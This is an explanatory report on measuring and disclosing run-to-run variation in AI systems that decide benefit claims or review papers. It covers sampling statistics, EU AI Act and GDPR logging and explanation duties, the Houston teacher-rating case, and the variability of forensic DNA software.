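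The office must then correct for the extra close cases by weighting each group by its share of the caseload. Suppose 5 percent of its applications are close, and it tests 100 close ones and 100 ordinary ones. Pairwise disagreement is 30 percent in the close group and 1 percent in the ordinary group. The plain average is 15.5 percent, but the average for the whole caseload is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1, or about 2.5 percent. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, used the same kind of weighting in a study of AI reviews of submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Guo drew equal numbers of papers with low, middling and high human ratings, then weighted each group by its share of all submissions.

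Next, the office fixes the model version, the instructions, every temperature, and the stored results of any tools. The input must also be identical, down to the spaces. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) reports that changing only the white space in a paper changed its scores from two models that predict whether a conference will accept it. If the office rents its model, it should also run a few reference cases at the start and end of the test, which may reveal a large change of model partway through.

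The office should do the runs under the conditions in which it normally works, such as a busy Monday morning and a quiet night. Each session should include the whole set of cases, in a different order each time. If the office ran the housing claims on Monday and the disability claims on Sunday, it couldn't tell whether a difference in the results came from the type of claim or the server load.

The office also needs a rule for extracting a decision from each answer, and it should write that rule beforehand. Some runs will time out or end without a clear GRANT or REFUSE. Dropping them can make the system look more consistent than applicants will find it, so "no decision" should count as a third outcome. The pairwise formula then becomes 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the three outcomes. Guo also tested how much missing reviews could matter by giving every missing or excluded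 review the rating least favourable to the study's conclusion. This reduced the smallest difference between model versions, but only to 38 percentage points.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an application gets the same decision in every run. Its flip rate may still not be zero. If the true rate is f, the chance that n independent runs all miss the other decision is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

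f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Identical runs | 95% upper bound on the flip rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

An application that goes the other way one time in six has about a 5 percent chance of giving 16 identical answers in 16 runs, so 16 identical answers put a 95 percent upper bound of about one in six on how often the decision changes. With 30 or more identical answers, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound as the exact calculation. When some runs disagree, the usual choice is the exact binomial limits that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. For 3 refusals in 20 runs, the 95 percent limits on the true chance of REFUSE are 3 and 38 percent.

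The bound applies only if the runs are independent and represent normal working conditions. Greedy runs on an idle machine may all give the same result, so the office may learn no more from 300 of them than from one. If the decision flips only when the server is processing between 8 and 16 requests at once, none of the 300 will show it. Thirty runs in each of ten conditions would be much better evidence, though the conditions would still have to resemble those of an ordinary week.

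Running each of 1,000 applications 300 times would take 300,000 runs, which few offices will pay for. A cheaper plan is to run every application five times and then spend most of the remaining budget on those that received different decisions. Five runs will identify 94 percent of the applications that are equally likely to get either decision, but only 41 percent of those that come out as GRANT nine times in ten. The second stage should therefore also include a random sample of the applications whose decisions didn't change. For the applications whose decisions did change, the office should calculate flip rates from the second stage alone, because it selected them for that change and their first five runs will exaggerate how often it happens.

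More runs can't make up for too few cases. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), an AI agent graded the same 15 handwritten university exams twice, about a week apart. For the drawing questions, the confidence interval for its consistency ranged from poor to good. Grading those 15 exams fifty more times would have shown precisely how the agent grades those students, but not how it would grade the rest of the year group.

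The opposite mistake is to have thousands of cases and ignore the variation between runs. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that the common method of calculating error margins, repeatedly resampling the papers, doesn't cover that variation. The study measured it separately, with three runs of GPT-4o-mini on 11,513 papers at a temperature of 0.3. Only about 42 percent of the variance in single ratings came from differences between papers, and the rest came from differences between runs on the same paper.

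### What an average can hide

Two hypothetical offices each decide 1,000 applications, and both have an average pairwise disagreement of 1 percent. In the first, 980 applications always get the same answer and the other 20 have a 50 percent chance of either answer. In the second, every application has a 99.5 percent chance of getting its usual answer.

Running each application ten times would distinguish the two offices. The first would find about 20 applications with mixed decisions, most of them close to five to five. The second would find about 49, nearly all of them nine to one. In the first office, a small group of people have benefits that depend on chance. An officer could decide their cases, once the office has settled how much disagreement should trigger a referral. The second office has no such group, so it would have to make the whole system more consistent.

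Changes can also cancel out in an overall rate, as they did in Verma's tests. When Guo ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash a second time on about two dozen papers, three moved from the accept side to the reject side and two moved the other way. The number of acceptances dropped by only one, but five papers would have received a different verdict.

A report should therefore give the split for every case, or at least the number of cases with flip rates above 1, 10 and 30 percent. The office can also use the per-case results as a baseline for later changes. Guo found that rerunning Claude Opus 4.6 moved one paper across the line between accept and reject, and rerunning Opus 5.5 also moved one. Switching from the older version to the newer moved 15 of 22 papers, all downwards, which is far more than reruns could explain. Without the reruns, Guo could not have ruled out chance so easily. *Style over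 Substance?* (2026), a study of whether AI reviewers reward writing style, also measured how much scores vary between runs before interpreting the effect of rewriting a paper. It had each model review ten papers ten times. Ten papers give a rough idea of typical variation, but they could easily include no close cases.

### Ten reviews of the same paper

*Can We Believe AI Peer Review?*, published in October 2026 by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, measured how often AI reviewers change their scores for the same paper. According to Voss's *56.5% Score Drift* (2026), several models reviewed each of 200 papers submitted to ICLR in 2025 and 2026 ten times under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs to 56.5 percent of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for a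 little over 30 percent. The figure in Voss's title is therefore the share of papers whose scores stayed the same, not the share whose scores drifted.

The figure depends heavily on the number of runs. If every paper had the same chance of receiving its usual score, that chance would have to be about 94.4 percent per run, because 0.944¹⁰ is roughly 0.565. All the runs would then match on about 90 percent of papers with two runs, 56 percent with ten and 32 percent with twenty, and a researcher could report any of these as the same model's reproducibility.

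*PaperScorer* (2026), a study of how well models predict acceptance, reports that Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro made the same accept-or-reject decision in two passes on 89.4 percent of papers. Under the same assumption of equal chances, ten passes would be unanimous on about 56 percent of papers, almost exactly the Auckland figure. The tasks and outputs differ, so this match doesn't show that the two models are equally steady, but Gemini's higher raw percentage doesn't show that it is steadier either.

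But papers are unlikely to be equally close. The 56.5 percent could also come from a model that never changes its score on 56.5 percent of papers and picks between two scores with equal probability on the rest. Two runs would match on 78 percent of papers, and twenty runs would still be unanimous on 56.5 percent. Ten-run exact match alone can't distinguish this pattern from the first one, but counting the papers that split nine to one or five to five can.

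How often runs agree also depends on how fine the scale is. Suppose a model's marks for one paper range from 61 to 68 out of 100 over ten runs. On the 100-point scale the runs don't match. Rounded to the nearest ten, they split between 60 and 70. If the model only accepts or rejects, with the line at 50, they all agree. A coarser scale doesn't always help, because marks between 47 and 53 all round to 50 but fall on both sides of the line. In the Auckland study, scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5 to 100 percent of papers, depending on the model. Voss argues that a reviewer whose score for the same paper moves from 6 to 7 within a week isn't doing the basic job. That seems too harsh when both scores lead to the same decision, but it is fair for a borderline paper.

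Repeated ratings can also agree because the model uses only a small part of the scale. Guo asked twenty models to use ICLR's four-point rating scale, and 473 of their 475 reviews gave a 2 or a 3. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 23 of 24 papers a 2. A model that rates this way will give a paper the same rating on nearly every run, but its ratings carry little information. On papers from the previous year, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance. Its answers separated them noticeably better when Guo instead asked for each paper's percentile rank among all submissions.

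### Background temperature

An office that has set its model's temperature to zero may want one number for the randomness that remains. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) documented outputs that varied under settings meant to prevent variation. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes expressing this variation as a temperature. A service's background temperature is the setting at which a perfectly stable system would vary as much as the service does at zero, averaged over the conditions in which the service runs.

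No perfectly stable system is available, so they use a small model on their own hardware as a stand-in. Their main experiment tested OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano, which they reached through Microsoft's cloud:

1. They sent it 200 questions 100 times each at temperature zero, and limited the answers to 32 tokens.
2. For each question, they calculated the share of runs that gave the most common answer, word for word.
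3. They put the same questions to the small model 32 times each, at many temperatures from 0 to 1, and calculated the same shares.
4. They looked for the temperature at which the two sets of 200 shares were most alike. Their measure was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones.

The best match was at a temperature of 0.05, where the distance was 0.12. With a different small model as the reference, the best match was at a temperature of 0.10. The reported temperature, 0.075, is the average of the two. Shorter tests on 30 questions gave 0.065 for gemini-2.0-flash, 0.015 for grok-3-mini and 0 for claude-sonnet-4.

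For the benefit office, a temperature of 0.075 would almost never change the decision on an application with logits of 2.0 and 1.0. With logits of 2.0 and 1.9, it would lead to a refusal about 21 percent of the time. These figures are rough because they assume that the hidden variation behaves like sampling. Sampling can select any token, however unlikely, but a rounding error of limited size can't reverse a large gap between logits.

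The estimates are also rough. Changing the reference model doubled the result for gpt-4.1-nano, so the third decimal place means little. The 32-token limit is a bigger problem. The answers in Thinking Machines Lab's Feynman test first differed at the 103rd token, so a test that stopped at 32 would have estimated that system's background temperature as zero. The method also compares wording, so it can't show how often decisions change. It is most useful for comparing one service with itself, for example at noon and at midnight, using the same questions, answer length and reference model.

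### Reporting the result

*Randomness in large language models* (Coqueret, Llull and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers who use models to produce data, for example by classifying company filings as positive or negative, should treat the outputs as draws from a distribution rather than as fixed measurements. On this view, a single run of the benefit system is like one respondent in a poll. The variation also carries over into anything calculated from the outputs, and the paper traces it from the filing classifications into regression results.

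They conclude that researchers who rely on a company's online service generally can't reproduce results exactly, and they propose a reporting standard for both the article and its replication package (the data and code that let others repeat the work). They also offer guidance for authors and for the journal data editors who check these packages.

*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers report the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the software, and, for online services, the date of access. It also recommends running the task several times, with more runs where results vary more, and reporting the variation.

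Under the same guideline, a second study successfully repeats the first if its results fall within margins chosen in advance, even if the labels aren't identical. For instance, its average might have to be within two standard deviations of the original average, with similar limits for the spread of results and for disagreement on individual items. The benefit office needs the limits on individual items because its average could stay within the margin while decisions on individual cases changed.

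Basing margins on standard deviations makes the test easier for an erratic system to pass, because its margins are wider. Suppose the office's refusal rate averages 27 percent over several rounds of testing. A later round passes at anything from 25 to 29 percent if the standard deviation between rounds is 1 point, but at anything from 17 to 37 percent if it is 5 points. The office would do better to set a limit in percentage points, based on how much change it could justify to applicants, and then run the system enough times to tell whether it stays within that limit.

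## Establish what public bodies owe the people they decide about

The amount of variation the benefit office can justify to applicants depends partly on their legal rights. A rule might require the office to give the same answer twice, keep a record, state its reasons or let people challenge the decision. The office can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. Even if its system refuses a claim on every run, the applicant may have no explanation and no way to contest the refusal.

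In the European Union, the main rules are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulates the use of personal data. In the United States, the Constitution guarantees due process, meaning a fair procedure before a public body takes away someone's liberty or property. In 2017, a federal court in Texas applied that guarantee to computer-generated ratings of teachers. None of the provisions in the table requires bitwise determinism.

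| Rule | The same answer twice | A record | A reason | A chance to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | No | Yes, of certain events | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | No, but consistent accuracy and robustness | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | No | Yes, for at least six months | No, only notice that the office uses AI | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | Yes | No, though the reason may help |
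| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | No | Not directly | Yes | Usually |
| US due process, in the Houston case | No | Enough to check the result | Yes | Yes |

### Logs and consistent performance under the AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. The duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and on the deployer, which uses it. The benefit office is a deployer, and also the provider if it built the system itself.

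Article 12, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot new risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its release, and monitor its daily operation. These purposes concern the system as a whole, and none of them is to help a particular applicant appeal.

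Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must cover when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For benefit decisions, the article doesn't expressly require the office to log the application, the answer or the seed, but it does require a level of traceability that suits the system's purpose. An applicant could reasonably argue that a system for deciding claims isn't traceable unless its log links each claim to its answer, though the wording doesn't settle this.

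The reference to substantial modifications gives the office a firmer reason to log the model version. The annotated copy of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. An unannounced model update could be one, and it would be hard to detect from a log that doesn't record the version.

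Article 15 comes closest to requiring repeatable answers. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The phrase "in those respects" limits the consistency requirement to these three properties. A system's accuracy can stay the same every month even if individual applicants would get different answers on a second run.

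Recital 74, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls more broadly for high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, without limiting this to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An applicant could cite it to argue that repeated runs should agree. However, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that recitals are not strictly binding and that the Act never defines consistent performance, which leaves it unclear how a provider could ensure it.

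A later paragraph of Article 15 may be more useful to the applicant. It requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Nolte and colleagues interpret this as covering unintentional causes, while the cybersecurity rules cover deliberate attacks. A refusal that depends on how many other requests are processed in the same batch looks like an unintentional inconsistency. Sampling is harder to classify because the operator chose it, but an office that could turn it off with one setting would struggle to argue that its system was as resilient as possible.

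Even on this reading, the duty is to do what is possible. It doesn't require bit-identical outputs, and a provider might meet it by using batch-invariant kernels or by sending near-tied cases to an officer. Nolte and colleagues observe that machine-learning research mostly tests models, but the duty applies to the whole system. A supplier therefore can't meet it just by showing that the model is stable if the office's server and tools still change the answer.

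Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance. The flip rate could become one such measure. Under the article, the instructions for use currently have to state only the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it.

### Six months of logs and longer appeals

Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically. The retention period must be appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Article 19 (reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide to the Act) places the same duty on providers. Each has to keep only the logs under its control. If the office rents its system, it may hold the applications and answers while the supplier holds the records of batches and hardware, so an investigator might need records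 from both.

National law usually sets how long people have to challenge an official decision. In Germany, a claimant normally has one month to object to a benefit decision, or a year if the letter didn't properly explain how to object. Even after the deadline, the office must generally correct an unlawful refusal of social benefits, and it may owe up to four years of arrears. Logs kept for six months would cover the one-month deadline, but not the one-year deadline or the four years of arrears.

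The log can also disappear during an appeal that began on time. Suppose the office refuses a claim on 10 January and the applicant objects on 9 February. The office rejects her objection in May, and she goes to court in June. If the office keeps logs for exactly six months, it will delete hers on 10 July, probably before a judge has looked at the case.

The six-month retention period is only a minimum, and an office whose appeals often last a year would struggle to defend it as appropriate to the system's purpose. The office should base its retention period on its own appeal deadlines and suspend deletion as soon as someone objects. The GDPR limits how long organisations may keep personal data, but an unfinished appeal is a good reason to keep the relevant log.

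### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed many of these duties. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Articles 12, 15, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including benefit decisions. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

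If the office starts using its system before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, it has until 2 August 2030 to comply, the deadline the European Parliament and Council set for systems intended for public authorities. Replacing the model could count as a significant change and make the duties apply sooner.

The date Article 86 starts to apply is less clear. It gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but does not have to run the system again.

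The Omnibus postponed only parts of Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The copy of *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which predates the amendment, gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. On this reading, an applicant whom the office refuses today can already ask for an explanation.

But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. A deployer could therefore argue that no one can use Article 86 until 2 December 2027. It could also argue that the transitional rule for existing systems delays the right further, because that rule covers the whole Act except its list of banned practices. The articles don't resolve the question. An office would be unwise to rely on the later dates, since the GDPR may already entitle the applicant to much of the same information.

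### The draft logging standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill in what Article 12 leaves open. They are voluntary, but if the Commission accepts one, an organisation that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. As Nolte and colleagues describe, the Commission asked the European standards bodies to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025. The bodies missed that date, and the Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

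Two of the drafts deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one that builds on it. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 was out for comment. The German standards body DIN also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

The iTeh Standards free sample of an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 contains few fixed requirements about individual decisions. Organisations must choose which events to log based on risk, explain their choice in the technical documentation, and protect the logs. They must also be able to trace connections between events where risk management requires it and the technology allows it. The draft recommends timestamps for event entries.

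The sample also states that logs can include inputs, outputs, decisions, the state of the model and outside conditions such as user load. An office that uses a shared server would benefit from recording user load. But in a standard, "can" describes a possibility and imposes no duty. The sample doesn't mention seeds or repeat runs. The draft lists the required information in a later clause that readers have to buy.

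The contents page of the European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), closely follows Article 12, with sections on hazardous situations, substantial modifications, monitoring after release, monitoring by deployers, and remote biometric identification. The German engineering association VDE says the draft also covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log and what to put in the instructions for use. A supplier's promise to follow these drafts doesn't guarantee logs good enough to replay a decision, so an office buying a system now should specify in the contract what the logs must contain.

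### What the GDPR requires an office to explain

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A public body may still make them if, for example, a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

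Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation only where no other EU law already provides it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article may therefore remain secondary to the GDPR. It could still matter when an officer makes the final decision, because a decision can be based on a system's output without being solely automated.

The EU Court of Justice explained the GDPR right to an explanation in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check rated the customer a poor risk. The court held that people in this position can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so handing over a complex formula isn't enough.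 It may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The case didn't involve a random draw, so applying it to a sampled decision is an inference. Suppose the office samples at temperature 1 and the draw for the benefit case is 0.80, which is above the cut-off of 0.73 and so gives REFUSE. If the office tells the applicant only that her earnings were irregular, it leaves out the step that settled her claim. It would be more honest to tell her that the system gave her application a 73 percent chance of success and then refused it because of a random draw.

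The court wanted explanations people can understand, and few applicants know what a seed is, so the explanation above doesn't mention it. The office can keep the seed in the record for an expert and tell the applicant how likely each answer was.

Sampling also complicates the court's suggestion of explaining how different data would have changed the result. If the draw was 0.74, the applicant would have won if the logit for GRANT had been about 1.05 above the logit for REFUSE, only slightly more than the actual gap of 1.0. If the draw was 0.99, the gap would have had to be about 4.6. Two applicants with identical files could therefore receive very different advice about how close they came. The office would do better to explain how different facts would change the chance of success, and to state separately that a draw decided the case.

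If the office didn't save the random draw, it can't say what procedure it applied in that run, and rerunning the application won't reveal it. The same is true if the answer depended on server load and nobody recorded the load. The ruling therefore gives the office a strong reason to keep records, although it doesn't require a second run to give the same answer. If the office would be embarrassed to tell applicants that a random number decided their claims, it should stop sampling.

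The GDPR may change. The Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a wider package that included the Omnibus, but the amendments were not yet law when White & Case reported on the package in July 2026.

### The Houston teachers

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly with a score from EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS. The program compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the Texas average. The district divided each score by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, and sorted the results into five ratings, with the lowest for results below −2. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

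The teachers' union and nine teachers sued, and the opinion in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) describes how little they could check the scores. SAS kept its code and methods secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The union's expert could not either, despite having much more access to the code than any teacher. When the district found a mistake in a score, it refused to recalculate that score promptly, because it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could change other teachers' scores.

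The court wanted the teachers to be able to check whether their scores were accurate, which in this part of the opinion means only that working software calculated them from the right data according to SAS's own method. Whether the scores measure good teaching is a separate question. An examiner who could replay the calculation could check accuracy in this sense.

The Houston court relied on Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration (1982), a case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after failing drug tests. By the time they challenged the results, their urine samples no longer existed. An appeals court ruled that due process entitled them to test the samples themselves, and that a description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough. The Houston court held that teachers were likewise entitled to test the accuracy of their scores.

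The district replied that the Constitution doesn't require people to be able to replicate scores "down to the last decimal point". The court answered that the district calculated the scores to two decimal places, so an error of one hundredth could change a teacher's rating. The union's expert had similarly pointed out that −2.01 and −1.99 fall into different categories even though the difference between them isn't meaningful.

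An applicant needs the check to be precise enough to show whether an error could have changed the decision about her, which doesn't require bitwise determinism. A discrepancy in the second decimal place can change the rating of a teacher who scores −1.99 but not that of a teacher who scores 0.40. Similarly, a small discrepancy can change the benefit office's decision when its model's logits are nearly tied.

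The district had asked for summary judgment, a ruling in its favour without a trial. The court denied the request on the procedural due process claim, holding that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, but granted it on every other claim. The ruling was a partial victory for the teachers and did not finally decide whether the system was unconstitutional. The parties settled later that year.

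The central issue in the case was secrecy. Nothing in the opinion suggests that the program gave different scores when it ran twice on the same data. The teachers' closest complaint about variation was that the scores were too volatile, and too dependent on the choice of model and test, to be a rational way to judge them. The court rejected that argument, holding that even if the criticisms were taken at face value, the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools" that produce only marginal results. It drew on a Tennessee ruling that a 68 percent confidence level was good enough for awarding teachers' bonuses.

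Ending the secrecy would not make a random decision checkable. Suppose the benefit office publishes its model, code and instructions but doesn't save its seeds. The applicant can run the system as often as she likes, but she can't check the refusal she received in January. If the office had saved the seed, and its arithmetic were reproducible, she could check the refusal even though it involved chance.

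Banks may therefore be the more useful precedent for an unrecorded run. A new run can't show what happened in January, just as a new urine sample could not have shown what was in the old one. An American applicant could argue that by not recording the run, the office destroyed the only evidence she could have tested. She would first have to show a protected interest in the benefit. The Supreme Court has recognised one for people who already receive welfare, but it hasn't settled the question for first-time applicants.

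## Judge whether a varying output can serve as evidence in court

When an applicant's case reaches court, one side may offer a model's output as evidence of a fact. Suppose the benefit office accuses her of hiding earnings, and a caseworker testifies that a model found undeclared wages in her bank statements. The same model might have found none on a second run. American courts have already dealt with a similar problem in forensic DNA software, which uses random simulation and gives a slightly different result each time.

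### Why DNA software gives different results

A sample from a crime scene often contains DNA from several people. The laboratory examines it at a set of places on the genome, called loci, where the length of a repeated sequence varies from person to person. This produces a chart of peaks, whose positions show which lengths are present and whose heights show roughly how much DNA there is of each. With three or four people in the mixture, many combinations of genetic profiles could explain the same chart, so laboratories use software to weigh them.

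The software reports a likelihood ratio, or LR:

LR = P(peaks if the suspect contributed) / P(peaks if an unknown person contributed instead)

An LR of 1,000 means the peaks are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed. An LR of 1 favours neither side, and anything below 1 favours the defence. The LR isn't the odds that the suspect was at the scene, because those also depend on the other evidence.

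To calculate the ratio, the software has to account for unknowns, such as how much DNA each person left and how badly it has decayed. It can't try every possible value, so many programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo. The program starts with guessed values and proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the new values explain the peaks better, and sometimes if they explain them worse. Over many thousands of steps, it spends the most time on the most probable explanations, and it weights each explanation by the time spent on it. A different random seed produces a different sequence of steps, so two runs of the same length give slightly different weights.

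The program multiplies its results across the loci, so small differences between runs can compound. If one run's result were 10 percent higher than another's at each of 20 loci, its final LR would be 6.7 times as high (1.1²⁰). If the direction of the difference varied randomly from locus to locus, the differences would mostly cancel, and the two LRs would typically differ by a factor of about 1.5.

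### How much the runs differ

*A collaborative study on the precision of the Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Riman, Bright and colleagues, 2024) isolated the effect of the random simulation. The participants were the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the FBI and ESR, a New Zealand institute that helped develop STRmix, a leading DNA program. The three laboratories used the same input files, software version and settings, but different seeds and computers. Changing the computer added no variation, so the remaining differences came from the simulation alone. This suggests that an analyst who records the seed should be able to replay a DNA calculation on another machine. A language model on a shared server is harder to check, because its arithmetic can also change with the hardware and the load.

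At default settings, the LR can change as much as tenfold between two runs on the same case, according to *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with strict convergence criteria reduces run-to-run variability* (Susik, Schönborn and Sbalzarini, 2022). A tenfold change makes little practical difference when the LR is 10²⁸, but it matters much more near a boundary in the verbal scales that some experts use. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes suggests "moderately strong support" for an LR between 100 and 1,000 and "strong support" between 1,000 and 10,000. Suppose a program's LRs for one sample centre on about 630, and their base-10 logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.3. In about one run in four, the LR will exceed 1,000, and the jury will hear "strong support" instead of "moderately strong support". Expert witnesses usually report a single number, so courts often don't know that another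 run could have produced a different one.

Earlier researchers had attributed this variation to the randomness of the method. Susik and colleagues argue that the programs mostly stop too soon. A program normally runs several separate simulations, called chains, and compares them. The Gelman–Rubin diagnostic divides the variation across all the chains by the variation within each one, and a result near 1 means that the chains give similar results. By default, STRmix runs for a fixed number of steps and then reports a similar ratio for one summary quantity, with a target of 1.2. The program that Susik and colleagues wrote runs until the diagnostic is below 1.05 for every quantity it estimates.

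They ran their program 100 times on a four-person mixture and compared the results with published STRmix results. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the LR was 8.8 to 11 times smaller with their program, depending on how the laboratory had processed the peaks. In the example above, that would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.03, and practically no run would exceed 1,000. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because they had also changed the sampling method and the statistical model. But it shows that a laboratory can use random simulation without accepting tenfold changes in the LR.

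### Larger sources of disagreement

Results for the same sample can vary far more between laboratories than between repeated runs. In *STRmix™ collaborative exercise on DNA mixture interpretation* (2019), 174 participants analysed the same two mixtures with the same program. For the mixture with plenty of DNA, their LRs ranged from 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10²⁹. For the mixture with very little, they ranged from 20,000 to 8 million, and five participants either excluded the suspect or called the comparison inconclusive. In the exercise, the largest cause of variation was the number of people participants assumed were in the mixture, followed by the loci they left out and the way they processed the peaks, while random variation between runs was the smallest.

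*Extending the Discussion on Inconsistency in Forensic Decisions and Results* (2024) re-examined a trial between laboratories and also found that randomness contributed least to the variation in results, which was considerable overall. Judgments about individual cases and differences in laboratory policy contributed more. A laboratory could therefore run its program fifty times, get nearly the same LR every time, and still be far from the figure another competent laboratory would report.

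The choice of program can matter even more. Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a federal criminal case in which experts applied two programs to the same item of evidence. STRmix gave an LR of 24 in favour of the suspect not having contributed. TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million in favour of the suspect having contributed, depending on the population used for comparison. The results differ by a factor of at least 29 million. Thompson traced this gap, which rerunning either program would not have revealed, to differences in the models' settings and methods, the threshold for counting a peak, and the estimated proportions of the mixture, and to a special procedure that TrueAllele used at some loci.

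A result can also be stable and wrong. Susik and colleagues tested their program on a mixture from a NIST exercise. The exercise included a false suspect whose profile the organisers had designed to overlap with the real contributors' profiles at every locus. When the program assumed the correct number of contributors, four, it gave an average LR of about 430 over ten runs in favour of including this person. When it assumed three, it excluded the same person by about 460 million to one. One unlucky seed didn't cause the false inclusion, and recording the seed would only have let an examiner reproduce the error.

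In a presentation on DNA software, Kalafut (2022) quotes a draft NIST report that defines a highly reliable method as one that "consistently produces accurate results". Repeated runs test only whether the results are consistent. To test accuracy, a laboratory needs samples from known people, and Thompson stresses that those samples should closely resemble the evidence in the case.

### When a judge asks a chatbot

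In Matter of Weber (2024), a dispute over a family trust in New York, an expert witness had used Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to check his calculation of damages. He couldn't remember what he had asked it or say which sources it had used. The judge tried it himself, asking what $250,000 invested in a particular fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. Three of the court's computers gave $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. The judge acknowledged that the differences were small but held that they still called Copilot's reliability into question.

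Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so moving to another office computer during the test mainly meant starting a new conversation. The answers could have differed because of sampling, different search results or changes in the arithmetic, and the test couldn't show which.

The answers differed by only about 0.3 percent, which is tiny compared with a tenfold change in a likelihood ratio. But the fund's published prices and dividends determine one correct value, so at least two of the three answers were wrong. DNA software uses simulation because an exact calculation would take too long, but an analyst could have calculated the fund's value in a spreadsheet, so there was no comparable reason to tolerate random variation. The expert's missing records were a more serious problem than the 0.3 percent difference, because nobody could check the calculation he had relied on.

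The court ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should first go through a Frye hearing, where the judge decides whether specialists in the field generally accept the method. The ruling came from a trial-level court, so other New York judges don't have to follow it.

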